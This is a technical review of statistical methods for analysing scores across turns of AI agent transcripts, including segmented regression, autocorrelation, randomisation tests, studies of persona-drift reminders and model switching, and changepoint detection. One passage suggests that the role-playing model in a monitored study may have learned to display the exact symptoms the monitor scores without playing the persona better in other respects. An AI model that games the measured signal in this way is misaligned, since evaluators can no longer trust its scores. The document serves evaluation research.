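| Method | Coverage, all lengths | Coverage, 20 and 50 points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 81.3% | 84.3% |
| Prais-Winsten | 92.2% | 88.0% |
| ARMA errors, chosen by fit | 88.3% | 80.8% |
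| Newey-West | 82.9% | 74.3% |
| The true noise model | 82.9% | 65.2% |

Surprisingly, the noise model that had generated the data (last row) performed worst in short series, because it has three dependence parameters to estimate and Prais-Winsten has one. Wider intervals can restore coverage, but they reduce power. In series of 50 independent points, the true model with a refined version of the Satterthwaite adjustment averaged 9.4 degrees of freedom, against 47 for ordinary regression, and its power was 33% instead of 42%.

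Bottomley and colleagues recommend Prais-Winsten, while Turner and colleagues prefer REML. The two results are compatible because Bottomley and colleagues' main comparison didn't include REML. Their regression also left out the slope change. The standard model for a transcript includes it, and this extra coefficient can fit noise, so coverage would probably be lower than in the table.

Newey-West standard errors can produce many false positives when dependence lasts. Linden's simulations used one treated series and four comparison series, with 10 to 100 periods and noise that depended on the previous two or three periods. Under strong, persistent dependence, tests for a slope change that didn't exist were significant about 22% of the time in the shortest series and 50–57% of the time at 100 periods. A longer transcript would therefore not solve the problem.

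Linden's coverage figures of 90–94% for Prais-Winsten imply a false-positive rate of 6–10%, and some runs reached 13%, though Linden describes the rate as close to 5%. Even so, Prais-Winsten has far fewer false positives than Newey-West. Linden built a real effect into one artificial dataset on blood glucose. Newey-West detected it (p < 0.001) and Prais-Winsten did not (p = 0.24), but Newey-West would often have given a significant result without an effect too.

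The choice of method matters in real data series about as long as a transcript. Turner and colleagues reanalysed a study of a hospital that began cleaning rooms with bleach, which had 10 monthly infection rates from before the change and 24 from after. The estimated drop was similar under every method, but its p-value ranged from 0.002 with Newey-West to 0.095 with REML and the Satterthwaite adjustment. The Durbin-Watson test suggested no autocorrelation. When Turner and colleagues reanalysed 190 published series, two methods disagreed about significance in 4–25% of cases, depending on the pair. They therefore encourage analysts to name their method in advance.

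For a transcript of 24 to 50 turns, REML with AR(1) noise and the Satterthwaite adjustment seems the best default, with Prais-Winsten as a check. With fewer than 12 turns, an analyst can use ordinary regression but should say that its intervals are probably too narrow. All these simulations assumed linear trends and well-behaved continuous noise. A judge's grades on a five-point scale may not meet those assumptions.

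It may be better to estimate the autocorrelation, r, from other transcripts of the same agent, scored in the same way. An operator usually has many of these, and they give a far more precise estimate. Bottomley and colleagues point out that intervals have exactly the right coverage when the noise parameters are known. The borrowed value must suit the transcript being analysed, so the analyst should also try higher and lower values. A Bayesian model can do this formally by starting from a range of plausible autocorrelations. Among the estimators that Krone and colleagues compared, a Bayesian one had the least bias, although none did well with only 10 points.

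### Resampling one transcript

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new datasets from the observed one and repeating the analysis on each. Schessl's approach of drawing whole conversations cannot measure uncertainty from one transcript, because every draw is the same conversation and the estimate never varies.

The alternative is to resample blocks of turns. The analyst fits the two lines, cuts the residuals into overlapping blocks of, say, five turns, and draws eight blocks at random to make 40 new residuals. The analyst then adds these to the fitted lines to make an artificial transcript and refits the model to get a new level change. The standard deviation of the level changes over 2,000 repetitions estimates the standard error. The method resamples residuals because resampling the raw scores would mix turns from before and after the reminder.

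The block bootstrap assumes that the noise behaves the same way throughout the transcript and that dependence dies out within a block, because joining resampled blocks breaks any dependence between them. With r = 0.5, the true variance factor is 3. Blocks of five reproduce about 2.2, much like Newey-West with four lags. Blocks of ten reproduce 2.6, but then each artificial transcript has only four blocks. The residuals are also smaller and less dependent than the true errors, so a block bootstrap is unlikely to beat REML at this length.

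A parametric bootstrap avoids the joins by generating new noise from a fitted AR(1) model. Bottomley and colleagues mention this method as an option for very short series. It still uses the low estimate of r unless the analyst corrects that first.

### Choosing the turn at random

A randomisation test needs no estimate of autocorrelation, but the operator must choose the turn of the intervention at random. *Randomized single-case AB phase designs* (Michiels and Onghena, 2018) describes the test for the single-person version of the interrupted time series, where A is the baseline and B the treatment. *Improved Randomization Tests for a Class of Single-Case Intervention Designs* (Levin, Ferron and Gafurov, 2023) credits the procedure to Eugene Edgington, who developed it about forty years earlier.

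Suppose the operator wants at least ten turns on each side of the reminder in a 40-turn transcript. The harness picks the first affected turn at random from turns 11 to 31, which gives 21 possibilities. The analyst calculates the level change at the chosen turn, then repeats the calculation as if the reminder had arrived at each of the other 20. The p-value is the share of the 21 results that are at least as large as the real one.

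If the reminder does nothing, the scores would have been the same whichever turn the harness had picked. The real turn is then a random draw from 21, and the chance that it gives the largest result is 1 in 21, or 4.8%, however strongly the scores depend on each other. The analyst may use any statistic, such as a difference in means, as long as the choice doesn't depend on the results.

The drawback is low power. Here the smallest possible p-value is 4.8%, so the real turn must give the largest estimate of the 21 to reach significance. If there is a genuine jump at turn 21, placing the break at turn 20 or 22 gives nearly the same estimate, and if one of those two estimates is slightly larger, the p-value doubles to 9.5%. A 30-turn transcript with the same minimum lengths has only 11 possible turns, so its p-value can never fall below 9%. *Testing delayed, gradual, and temporary treatment effects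 in randomized single-case experiments* (2023) also warns that these tests may miss small effects, and that their conclusions apply to the case studied and not to a wider population.

More switches between phases allow more possible schedules, which lowers the smallest p-value the test can give. *Randomized Single-Case Experimental Designs in Healthcare Research* gives an example with 24 measurements in four alternating phases of at least three measurements each, which allows 455 schedules and a p-value as low as 0.002. *A Randomized Case Series Approach to Testing Efficacy of Interventions* (2021) describes designs that randomise every measurement occasion separately. A harness could do the same by randomising whether a reminder is present at each turn. The test would remain valid, but carry-over between turns could obscure the difference between turns with and without the reminder.

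Levin and colleagues found that also randomising the order of the two phases markedly increases power. In the 40-turn example, a coin toss would decide whether the agent starts with or without the reminder, doubling the number of schedules to 42.

*Power of a randomization test* (2020) stresses that researchers must fix the range of possible starting points beforehand and then draw one at random. Otherwise, the p-value may not be valid. Waiting for the baseline to become stable before intervening breaks this rule, and so does using a harness that inserts a reminder whenever the agent's score falls too low. In the second case, the score would probably have recovered somewhat anyway, and that recovery would look like an effect of the reminder.

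### Trying turns where nothing happened

It's too late to randomise in existing transcripts. The analyst can still apply Campbell and Stanley's check by comparing the level change at the reminder with the level changes at placebo turns, where no event took place.

The placebo tests should use only turns from before the event, because the real shift would distort their estimates. With 20 baseline turns and at least five on each side of every break, there are 11 possible placebo breaks. Their tests reuse the same scores, so they are far from independent. Each placebo estimate is also noisier than the real one because it uses half as many turns, so the analyst should compare t values or cut the segments around the real event to the same length.

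Placebo turns are better for exposing a faulty method than for proving an effect. The share of them that show a larger estimated change than the real turn is not a valid p-value, because the real turn wasn't chosen at random. For example, a harness may insert reminders exactly when a task gets harder, and ordinary turns can't show how much the added difficulty alone would change the score.

In *Did ChatGPT or Copilot use alter the style of internet news headlines?*, Brogly and McElroy (2025) measured 175 features of grammar and content in 451 million headlines and links, averaged by day. They fitted 350 ordinary regressions, one per feature for each of two release dates. They did not correct for autocorrelation, citing the number of models and limits on time and memory.

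They also tested the release dates of earlier models, including Gopher, which to their knowledge never had a public interface. Of the features whose trend changed after ChatGPT or Copilot, 91 also showed a change after one of these placebo dates. Brogly and McElroy discarded those, leaving 13. With 175 features, even a valid test at the 5% level would produce about nine false positives per date, so the 13 are also weak evidence. Uncorrected autocorrelation could explain many of the 91, but so could slow changes in the news or in the websites sampled, and the placebo tests cannot distinguish between these explanations.

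## What have studies found after intervening at a known turn?

Most published evidence on interventions at a known turn comes from comparing many conversations that had the intervention with many that didn't, so it describes typical effects, not the effect in any one transcript.

### Reminders in 1,200 conversations

*Prompting Against Persona Drift*, by Leins, Haase and colleagues, comes closest to a segmented regression. One model played a student with ADHD describing a school day, and another played a friend who asked questions. Each conversation had 28 turns, counting every message as a turn, so the student replied 14 times. At a checkpoint after every fourth message, four judge models rated the latest four messages for 18 symptoms. The combined score runs from 0 to 54, and a falling score means the model is losing the persona. Each conversation has seven scores, each covering two of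 the student's replies.

The team tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B, each with a high- and a moderate-intensity persona, under six conditions, with 25 conversations for each combination. The control received no prompts. Two conditions received prompts on a fixed schedule, after checkpoints 2, 4 and 6. One received the full persona description, and the other received a two-sentence reminder to follow it. Two adaptive conditions used the same texts, but only when the score had moved about 4.3 points or more from its value at checkpoint 1. In the third adaptive condition, a monitor model compared each symptom's current rating with its rating at checkpoint 1 and wrote a short instruction on what to correct. The software removed each prompt from the input after one reply.

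| Prompt | Timing | Mean final score | Change per checkpoint after checkpoint 2 | Reduction in decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7.6 | −2.39 | – |
| Full persona | Fixed | 13.2 | −1.56 | 35% |
| Full persona | Adaptive | 12.9 | −1.47 | 38% |
| Short reminder | Fixed | 10.9 | −1.86 | 22% |
| Short reminder | Adaptive | 10.6 | −1.74 | 27% |
| Behaviour-specific | Adaptive | 18.9 | −0.32 | 87% |

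All conditions started at 26 to 28 points, and none of the prompts stopped the decline. The percentages cover only the period after checkpoint 2. Over the whole conversation, behaviour-specific instructions reduced the average fall by 61%, from 19.9 to 7.7 points.

Adaptive timing had no overall advantage. The slopes under fixed and adaptive timing differed by 0.11 points per checkpoint in favour of adaptive timing, with a 95% interval from −0.08 to 0.29. Adaptive timing also used more prompts, with a median of five short reminders or four full descriptions per conversation, compared with three on the fixed schedule. Repeating the full persona worked somewhat better than the short reminder, but the difference was not significant at either persona intensity.

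The 87% figure needs more caution. The monitor saw ratings of the same 18 symptoms used to measure the outcome, so the student may have learned to display those symptoms without playing the persona better in other respects. The monitor also used the recent conversation and wrote new text each time. The study does not show which of these features mattered, and it did not compare the monitor with a version that intervened on a fixed schedule.

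### Why one slope is hard to interpret

Leins and colleagues used a mixed model, a regression in which each conversation has its own starting level and rate of change, spread around the average for its condition. The average score at checkpoint k is:

score = b₀ + b₁ min(k − 1, 1) + b₂ max(k − 2, 0)

Here b₀ is the score at checkpoint 1, b₁ is the change from checkpoint 1 to checkpoint 2, and b₂ is the change per checkpoint after that. The percentages in the table compare b₂ with its value in the control. The model therefore allows the slope to change at checkpoint 2 but doesn't allow a jump. If a prompt permanently raised the score by 3 points from checkpoint 3 onwards and left the decline unchanged, the estimated slope difference would be 0.43 points per checkpoint.

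The scores on the fixed schedule rose and fell with the prompts. With the full persona, scores changed by an average of +0.82 between checkpoints when a prompt came in between and −5.19 when none did. With short reminders, the averages were −0.55 and −4.77. The averages without a prompt include the steep fall from checkpoint 1 to checkpoint 2, but that fall doesn't account for the whole difference.

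Prompts whose effects fade can produce a gentler slope even if the underlying decline is the same as the control's. Suppose each prompt raises the next score by 4 points, and half of the remaining effect disappears by each later checkpoint. On the fixed schedule, the scores at checkpoints 3 to 7 would then exceed the control's by 4, 2, 5, 2.5 and 5.25 points. A straight line fitted to checkpoints 2 to 7 would fall by 0.71 points less per checkpoint than the control's, a 30% reduction in slope. The average change across an interval with a prompt would be about +0.9, close to the value observed for the full persona.

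If the slopes truly differ by 0.71, the gap would widen to 8.5 points by checkpoint 14. If the effects fade instead, the gap would never exceed 5.3 points however long the schedule continued, and it would soon close if the prompts stopped.

An additional experiment suggests that the effect of a prompt fades. The team ran 200 more conversations with each text, prompting after every checkpoint from 2 to 6. At checkpoint 6, which had no prompt just before it on the original schedule, the new scores were higher by 4.59 points for the full persona and 3.43 for the reminder. At checkpoint 7, which followed a prompt on both schedules, the differences were only 0.3 and 1.3 points. The two extra prompts seem to have had little lasting benefit, although the team generated these conversations separately and compared them with the originals only descriptively.

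The final scores therefore make the fixed schedule look better than it was, because the last checkpoint came just after a prompt. A better model for this schedule would include a fading effect for each prompt, as in Box and Tiao's approach, or at least the time since the latest prompt. Leins and colleagues also estimated each checkpoint separately and found that the fixed full-persona condition differed significantly from the control at checkpoints 3, 5 and 7, but not at 4 or 6.

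The control group is essential here because its decline also slows after checkpoint 2, even though nobody intervened. Its average scores and later slope imply a fall of about 8 points between the first two checkpoints, compared with 2.39 per checkpoint afterwards. An analyst with one treated conversation would have only those two checkpoints as a baseline, and extending the line through them would predict a score below zero by checkpoint 5. In the control group, the same method would find a slope change of about +5.6 points per checkpoint, nearly seven times the 0.83 by which the fixed full-persona prompts slowed the decline.

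The change across an interval with a full-persona prompt averaged +0.82 points with a standard deviation of 6.5, so the score must have fallen in many conversations despite the prompt.

### How long does one reminder last?

*ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark of persona drift in long coding sessions, tests persistence more directly. The researchers inserted a message once and plotted a judge's score over the next 100 messages. A message that restated the agent's identity and demonstrated the expected format kept the score near the top of the scale. When the message only repeated the goal word for word, the score moved back towards the control's.

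Placebo messages with a similar structure also raised the score, by 0.35 to 0.62 points. The identity message raised it about 0.9 points more than the placebos did. Part of a jump after a reminder may therefore come from the interruption itself rather than its content. An operator could check this by inserting a neutral message of the same length and format in some conversations.

The evidence is less clear for a task in which a model must keep an exact count while irrelevant text arrives at every step. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), a single reminder of the correct count had no visible effect in 5 of the 15 analysable runs. Of the eight runs that returned to the correct count, four later failed again, but with so few runs, the 95% interval for the relapse rate is 16% to 84%.

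Dongre and colleagues, whose reminders Leins and colleagues adapted, inserted them at turns 4 and 7 of simulated customer-service conversations. Divergence from the reference model dropped immediately for most models, but in some cases it then began to rise again. Their main results are averages over all turns, which were 6–12% lower with reminders. Those averages include the three turns before the first reminder, and a brief large drop could produce the same average as a small lasting one.

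The paper also estimated the level at which divergence would settle in its rewriting task. It reports that reminders consistently lowered this level, but the estimate for Llama 3.1 70B rose from 14.8 to 15.7 with reminders. The series are too short for a change in either direction to be strong evidence.

### Switching the model mid-conversation

In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) switched models for only the final turn of a conversation. They tested every ordered pair of nine models on 200 conversations from each of two benchmarks. CoQA asks ten questions about a passage, and Multi-IF adds instructions over three turns. A model switch should be a good case for estimating a level change, because it has a precise time and the new model stays in place afterwards. However, each conversation in this study has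 only one turn after the switch, so the design measures the difference at that turn and can't show whether the effect would last.

The baseline was a conversation written entirely by the later model. Compared with that, switching models changed the Multi-IF success rate by between −8 and +13 percentage points. Of 72 switches between different models, 18 had a significant effect on Multi-IF and 16 on CoQA. Chance alone would produce about four on each.

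An interrupted time series uses a different counterfactual, in which the first model continues. The choice matters a great deal, as these Multi-IF success rates show:

| Switch | With the switch | Later model throughout | First model throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to GPT-5 nano | 46.5% | 33.3% | 46.5% |
| GPT-5 nano to Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.4% | 42.9% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5 mini to Gemini 3 Flash | 43.9% | 50.0% | 43.4% |

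Switching from Sonnet to the much smaller GPT-5 nano gave a score 13 points above the study's baseline, but no different from staying on Sonnet. The other two switches look harmful against the study's baseline, but neutral or slightly beneficial compared with staying on the first model. The study's baseline shows how another model's history affects the new model, while an operator deciding whether to switch needs the comparison with the first model. Khraishi and colleagues also note that the Multi-IF score partly reflects how well the first model followed the early instructions, as well as behaviour after the switch.

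In *Contagious Fingerprints*, Tian (2026) replaced one model with another after turn 4 of a conversation. The user's messages were scripted in advance, so they couldn't react to the switch. Tian trained a classifier to recognise which model had written a reply. The new model's replies were closer to the first model's style by 6.5 on the log-odds scale, compared with its replies in a conversation it had written from the start. Six turns after the switch, the shift was still 6.2. This is evidence of a lasting difference in level, although Tian did not fit separate slopes.

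The imitation makes a switch harder to detect. The classifier recognised 97% of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's replies as not coming from Claude Sonnet 5.5 when DeepSeek wrote the whole conversation, but only 72% when it took over from Sonnet. A switch within a transcript may therefore produce a much smaller jump than separate conversations with the two models would suggest.

*The Handoff Tax* (2026) used identical sequences of user messages and varied the turn K after which a second model replaced the first. This design could show whether the effect of the switch depends on the length of the history the second model inherits. But the paper's summary results average over switch points, so they cannot separate an immediate drop from a gradual one.

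### Rewriting one turn, or scoring the whole conversation

Gholami, King and Flanigan (2026), in *ToolTurns*, made their comparison at a single turn. Their benchmark uses a model to simulate the user of a tool-using assistant. They wanted to improve the simulated user's messages, so a checker flagged 543 of 1,272 for problems such as repetition or ignoring what the assistant had said, and a second step rewrote 536 of them. The history before each message stayed the same.

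A separate rule-based program found 335 defects in the original messages and 197 in the rewritten ones, an average reduction of 0.257 per message (95% interval 0.207 to 0.308). The number of defects fell in 167 messages, rose in 37 and did not change in 332. In a blind comparison, people preferred the rewritten version in 76 of 120 pairs.

This is the clearest estimate of an immediate effect among these studies, because the two versions differ only in the message. However, it is a level difference at one turn, not a level change in a series. Gholami and colleagues did not regenerate the rest of the conversation, so the result can't be used to estimate persistence or slope. The study also lacks a comparison with simply generating a second draft, which might have had fewer defects too because the checker selected drafts that looked bad.

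In separate sets of conversations, the average score for a whole conversation was only slightly higher with the rewriting step (0.871 on a scale from 0 to 1) than without it (0.862). Such an average can easily hide an effect at some turns, because it also includes the unchanged turns.

*A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, by Liu, Zheng and colleagues, tested periodic grounding, a prompt repeated during the conversation to stop a chatbot from endorsing a user's unsupported beliefs. Nine simulated users each had three 12-turn conversations: one with periodic grounding, one with a single safety instruction, and one with neither. Judge models scored each conversation only as a whole, from −1 to 4, with higher scores for more endorsement.

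Periodic grounding lowered the average by 0.55 points relative to no intervention (p = 0.008). Its average was 0.03 points lower than with the single instruction (95% interval: 0.20 lower to 0.18 higher), so the study provides no evidence that repeating the prompt helped. The study reports only differences between whole conversations, which could come from a lower level at every turn, a slower rise, or a few much better replies. The team removed the prompts before judging, but a classifier could still identify the condition from the chatbot's text in 56% of cases, against 33% by chance, so the judges may have picked up on stylistic clues.

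### Estimating a trend without an interruption

Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, estimated slopes from much longer conversations. They replayed 100 scripts of 100 user messages to DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model answered every script with its default style, a sarcastic persona and a cold persona, which produced 90,000 replies. A judge model rated each reply from 1 to 7 on several qualities, and the team regressed the ratings on turn number:

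score = g₀ + g₁ × turn + error

The estimated change from turn 1 to turn 100 is 99g₁. For the sarcastic persona, the rating for inappropriate communication fell by 2.91 points with DeepSeek-V3 and 3.00 with GPT-4o-mini, but by only 0.15 with Gemini. The cold persona became warmer with all three models, and its rating for empathic language rose by 0.48 to 0.82 points.

Each persona's instructions were in place from the start, so the study estimates a slope, not a change in slope. The replayed scripts provide a useful comparison series. Reani and colleagues measured the distance between each persona's rating and the default style's rating for the same user message, which helps separate drift from changes in what the user asks. For the sarcastic persona, that distance shrank by about 2.5 points with DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini. A straight line may still miss a bend in the trend, especially because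 the software's sliding window eventually dropped old messages from the context.

The team clustered the standard errors by dialogue to allow for dependence between turns. For the slope, this method multiplies each residual by the turn's distance from the average turn and adds up the products within each dialogue. The variation in these sums between dialogues determines the standard error. The method allows for any kind of dependence between turns in the same dialogue, provided there are enough dialogues. A single transcript gives only one sum, which least squares always makes exactly zero, so the basic formula would give a standard error of zero however noisy the scores were.

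## How can the turn of an unknown change be located afterwards?

In the studies above, the researchers knew when they had intervened. An analyst who suspects that a hidden instruction has changed an agent's recommendations may have only the finished transcript and its scores. The analyst must then estimate how many changepoints the series contains and where they are. Statisticians call this problem offline because the whole series is available, unlike in live monitoring.

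### Squared error plus a penalty

Ten turn-level scores might be 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 5, 6, 5, 6 and 5. Their mean is 3.9, and the squared errors around it add up to 24.9. A break after turn 5 gives two segments with means of 2.4 and 5.4, and cuts the total to 2.4. Putting the break one turn earlier gives a total of 11.8, and one turn later gives 7.8.

Extra breaks keep reducing the error. The best second break brings it down to 2.2, and nine breaks, one between every pair of turns, bring it to zero without explaining anything. The usual solution is to charge a penalty for each break. Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley (2011), in *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost*, write the quantity to minimise as:

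C(segment 1) + C(segment 2) + … + βm

Here C measures how poorly a segment fits (in this example, its squared error around its own mean), m is the number of breaks and β is the penalty for each break. For the ten scores, one break gives the lowest total with any β between 0.3 and 22.5, but in a noisy transcript the choice of β often determines how many breaks are found.

A common penalty is β = 2σ² log n, where σ² is the noise variance. Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz (2022), in *Detecting A Single Change-point*, explain that, with independent noise, this penalty makes false breaks ever rarer as the series gets longer. The ten scores have a variance of about 0.3 within segments, so β is about 1.4.

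### Searching for the best set of breaks

Binary segmentation finds the best single break, splits the series there, and repeats the search within each part until no further break reduces the error by more than the penalty. It returns one list of breaks, which is not always the best one. Suppose a score is 3 throughout a 30-turn transcript except at turns 14 to 17, where it is 5. The squared error is 13.9 without a break, and the best single break reduces it only to 12.2. With a penalty of 4 per break, binary segmentation stops and finds no change. Two breaks would have reduced the error to zero with penalties totalling 8, which is less than the original 13.9.

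An exact search avoids this by building up the answer turn by turn. Let Q(s) be the lowest possible total cost for the first s turns. The last segment must start just after some earlier turn t, so:

Q(s) = the minimum over t < s of Q(t) + C(turns t + 1 to s) + β

Setting Q(0) to −β makes the first segment free of penalty. Killick and colleagues' PELT (Pruned Exact Linear Time) algorithm speeds this up by discarding values of t that can never again be best. In the ten-score example with β = 1.4, the best total for the first six turns is 2.6, with a break after turn 5, compared with 6.8 without a break. PELT can then rule out any segment that starts at turn 1 and continues past turn 6.

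PELT returns the list of breaks with the lowest penalised cost. In hourly wave heights from the North Atlantic, Killick and colleagues found 17 changes in variability with PELT and 6 with binary segmentation, which missed every change between 2008 and 2012. The difference between the two methods was negligible in simulations with only two breaks.

PELT's speed matters for series with thousands of points, but a 50-turn transcript has only 1,275 possible segments. An analyst can therefore find the best solution for each number of breaks and then compare the penalised totals, an approach that *Selective review of offline change point detection methods* (2018) calls cumbersome for long series. The comparison also shows how much the conclusion depends on β.

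A Bayesian changepoint model starts with prior probabilities for the number and positions of the breaks and updates them using the scores. It returns a probability for each number of breaks and for a break at each turn. If the analyst assumes that the ten scores contain exactly one break, that every position is equally likely beforehand, and that the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the probability is about 93% for a break after turn 5, 6% for one after turn 6, and 1% for all other positions together. These probabilities show the uncertainty better than a single list of breaks does, but they can mislead if the priors or the noise model are wrong.

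### Changes in mean, slope and variance

The squared-error cost above assumes that the score is flat between breaks. If the score instead rises steadily by 0.1 per turn for 40 turns, the squared error around a single mean is 53.3, and a break after turn 20 reduces it to 13.3. The search would place an abrupt change in the middle of a smooth drift, and with a low penalty it would add more breaks, fitting the drift as a series of steps. The analyst should therefore include a sloped line with no breaks among the candidate models.

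Changes in slope also need a different search. *Narrowest-Over-Threshold Change-point Detection* (Baranowski, Chen and Fryzlewicz, 2016) gives an example in which, scaled down to 40 turns, a score rises until turn 14, holds steady until turn 26 and then falls. The best fit with a single bend puts the bend at turn 20, where the slope doesn't change, so binary segmentation would first split the series there. Changes in mean don't cause this problem, because without noise the best single break always falls on a real one.

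Narrowest-over-threshold draws many stretches of the series at random and finds the best single break in each. It keeps the stretches where the evidence for a break exceeds a threshold and accepts the break from the shortest one, which is unlikely to contain two changes. It then repeats the search on either side and returns a list of breaks. Baranowski and colleagues give separate versions for changes in mean, bends in a continuous line, lines that can both bend and jump, and changes in mean and variance together. A series of 40 turns has only 780 possible stretches, so an analyst could check them all instead of drawing at random.

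To find a change in variance alone, the analyst needs a cost function that depends on the variance, usually the segment's length multiplied by the logarithm of its variance. This method can fail on a judge's grades, because a run of identical grades, such as three 4s, has a variance of zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the search will always isolate such a run. Setting a minimum variance prevents this.

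Counts, such as the number of failed tool calls per turn, also need their own measure of fit. Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz simulated series of 1,000 counts whose mean rose from 0.075 to 0.125 halfway through. A test designed for counts detected the change in 50% of the series, while a test for continuous scores, applied to transformed counts, detected it in 20%.

### Why the ordinary Chow test fails after a search

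The Chow test, which the economist Gregory Chow proposed in 1960, checks for a break at a turn chosen in advance. It compares the squared error of one regression for the whole series, S₀, with the errors of separate regressions before and after the break, S₁ and S₂:

F = [(S₀ − S₁ − S₂)/k] / [(S₁ + S₂)/(n − 2k)]

Here k is the number of coefficients in each regression, which is 1 for a mean and 2 for a line. For the ten scores with a break after turn 5, F is 22.5/0.3, or 75, which is above the 5% threshold of 5.3. F also exceeds the threshold for breaks after turns 3, 4 and 6, where it is 5.9, 8.8 and 17.4 respectively, so a significant result at a chosen turn doesn't show that the change happened exactly there.

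The 5.3 threshold applies to one test at a fixed turn. An analyst who tries every turn and reports the largest F has many chances to exceed it. By a rough calculation, searching the middle 70% of a 40-turn transcript with no real change would produce a "significant" break a quarter to a third of the time, even with independent noise.

In 1993 the econometrician Donald Andrews worked out how the largest F behaves when there is no break, so that analysts can compare it with a suitable threshold. The test usually excludes the first and last 15% of the series, where one of the two regressions would have very few points. These are the approximate 5% thresholds for 40 turns, using Andrews's large-sample results for the last column:

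| What can change | Turn fixed in advance | Largest F after a search |
|---|---|---|
| Level | 4.1 | 8.7 |
| Level and slope | 3.3 | 5.9 |

For short series, simulation is usually safer than a large-sample formula. Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz generate many series without a change, calculate the largest statistic in each, and set the threshold at the value that only 5% exceed. They found that one well-known large-sample formula gave thresholds about twice as high as necessary. For the ten scores, shuffling the order gives an exact probability. Only 2 of the 252 possible arrangements of five low and five high scores separate them completely, so an F of 75 or more has a probability of 0.8% if every order is equally likely.

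False breaks tend to fall near the start or end of the series, where a few odd scores can look like a separate segment. Occasional extreme scores make this worse. Requiring a minimum segment length, such as five turns, removes many of these false breaks and lowers the threshold, but it also prevents the search from finding shorter lapses.

### How autocorrelation and breaks imitate each other

Positive autocorrelation produces runs of high and low scores that look like segments. Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz show that AR(1) noise inflates the variance of the difference between the means of two long segments by the same factor as the variance of a long average. This factor is 3 when r = 0.5, so an F threshold of 8.7 is about as strict as a threshold of 2.9 with independent noise, and 2.9 is below the threshold for a single test.

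The noise estimate can add to the error. Many programs estimate σ² from the differences between neighbouring scores, because a single break affects only one difference. But autocorrelation makes neighbouring scores similar, so this method gives only (1 − r) times the true variance. With r = 0.5, the penalty should be three times the usual one, but the low variance estimate makes it half the usual one, a sixth of what is needed.

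A real break also inflates the estimated autocorrelation. The raw ten-score series has a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.56, but this falls to −0.73 when the analyst subtracts each segment's mean, because the scores in each segment alternate above and below that mean. *Autocorrelation Test under Frequent Mean Shifts* (2025) shows that a standard test for autocorrelation gives too many false positives when the mean shifts.

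The analyst therefore needs the breaks to estimate the autocorrelation and the autocorrelation to find the breaks. *Autocovariance Estimation in the Presence of Changepoints* (2021) describes two main approaches. One includes autocorrelation in the changepoint model, and the other removes it from the scores before searching for breaks. Removing it can hide a real break if the estimate is inflated. With r estimated at 0.56, subtracting 0.56 times the previous score from each score leaves the full jump of 3 at turn 6 but reduces it to 1.3 at later turns.

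*Detecting Abrupt Changes in the Presence of Local Fluctuations and Autocorrelated Noise* (Romano, Rigaill and colleagues, 2020) presents DeCAFS, an algorithm that models abrupt breaks, AR(1) noise, and a level that wanders slightly between breaks as a random walk. It fits all three together by minimising a penalised cost. To separate the random walk from the noise, it compares scores that are increasingly far apart in the sequence. The typical difference between scores keeps growing with a random walk but levels off with AR(1) noise.

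In simulations, Romano and colleagues counted a break as correct if it was within two observations of the true one. Raising the penalty alone worked well for autocorrelations up to about 0.5, and DeCAFS was the most accurate method above that, except in series with no breaks. They warn that a strongly wandering level and highly autocorrelated noise produce similar data. When they simulated a slow wave with no breaks, DeCAFS wrongly modelled the wave as autocorrelated noise in about half of the runs, which led to more false breaks.

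DeCAFS normally compares scores up to 15 observations apart, which leaves only 15 pairs at the longest distance in a 30-turn transcript. Estimating the autocorrelation r from the agent's other transcripts is probably more reliable here too, provided those transcripts don't contain unmodelled breaks. Setting r too high can also make real changes harder to detect. *An Efficient Likelihood Ratio Test for Online Changepoint Detection* (2026), a paper on live monitoring, reports simulations with independent noise in which detection power fell steadily as the assumed autocorrelation rose.

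### How uncertain is the located turn?

A longer transcript makes a change easier to detect but hardly improves the estimate of its position. As Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz explain, the scores nearest the change contain most of the information about where it is. The precision of the estimate depends mainly on the size of the change relative to the noise.

The table gives approximate values from standard theory for a single jump with long segments on both sides. The intervals extend about 11/d² turns each way, where d is the size of the jump in standard deviations of the noise. If the noise is AR(1) with r = 0.5 and the search ignores the dependence, the intervals are about three times as wide.

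| Jump (standard deviations) | Chance of finding the exact turn, independent noise | 95% interval, independent noise | 95% interval, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | ±11 turns | ±33 turns |
| 2 | 64% | ±3 turns | ±8 turns |
| 3 | 86% | ±1 turn | ±4 turns |

For a jump of one standard deviation with r = 0.5, the interval covers nearly all of a 40-turn transcript. A search that models the autocorrelation can locate the jump more precisely, because a sudden jump stands out when the noise changes slowly. In either case, the analyst should report a range of turns and look for possible causes within and before that range, since behaviour can shift some turns after its cause.

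The estimated size of the jump is also too large on average, because analysts estimate it only when they detect a change, and they tend to choose the position where the difference looks largest. In simulations with 100 points and a jump of half a standard deviation, Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz detected the change about half the time and overestimated its size by 62%. Increasing the series to 400 points reduced the overestimate to 7%, and doubling the jump instead reduced it to 6%. An analyst who finds a break at turn 17 and then fits a segmented regression as if that turn had been known in advance will therefore tend to report too large an effect and too small a standard error.

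### Changepoints within a single answer

Changepoint methods have rarely been applied within a single generated text. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) looked for tokens at which the likely outcome of an answer suddenly changes. They had GPT-3.5 write an answer using its most probable token at each step. At every position, they took up to ten tokens that each had a probability of at least 5%, and had the model complete the answer 30 times from each.

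A second model extracted the final answers. Weighting these answers by their probabilities gave a distribution of the outcomes still possible at each position. The distance between each distribution and the one at the start formed a series with one value per token. A Bayesian changepoint model, fitted to this series with a separate straight line for each segment, gave the probability of a break at each token and of each number of breaks.

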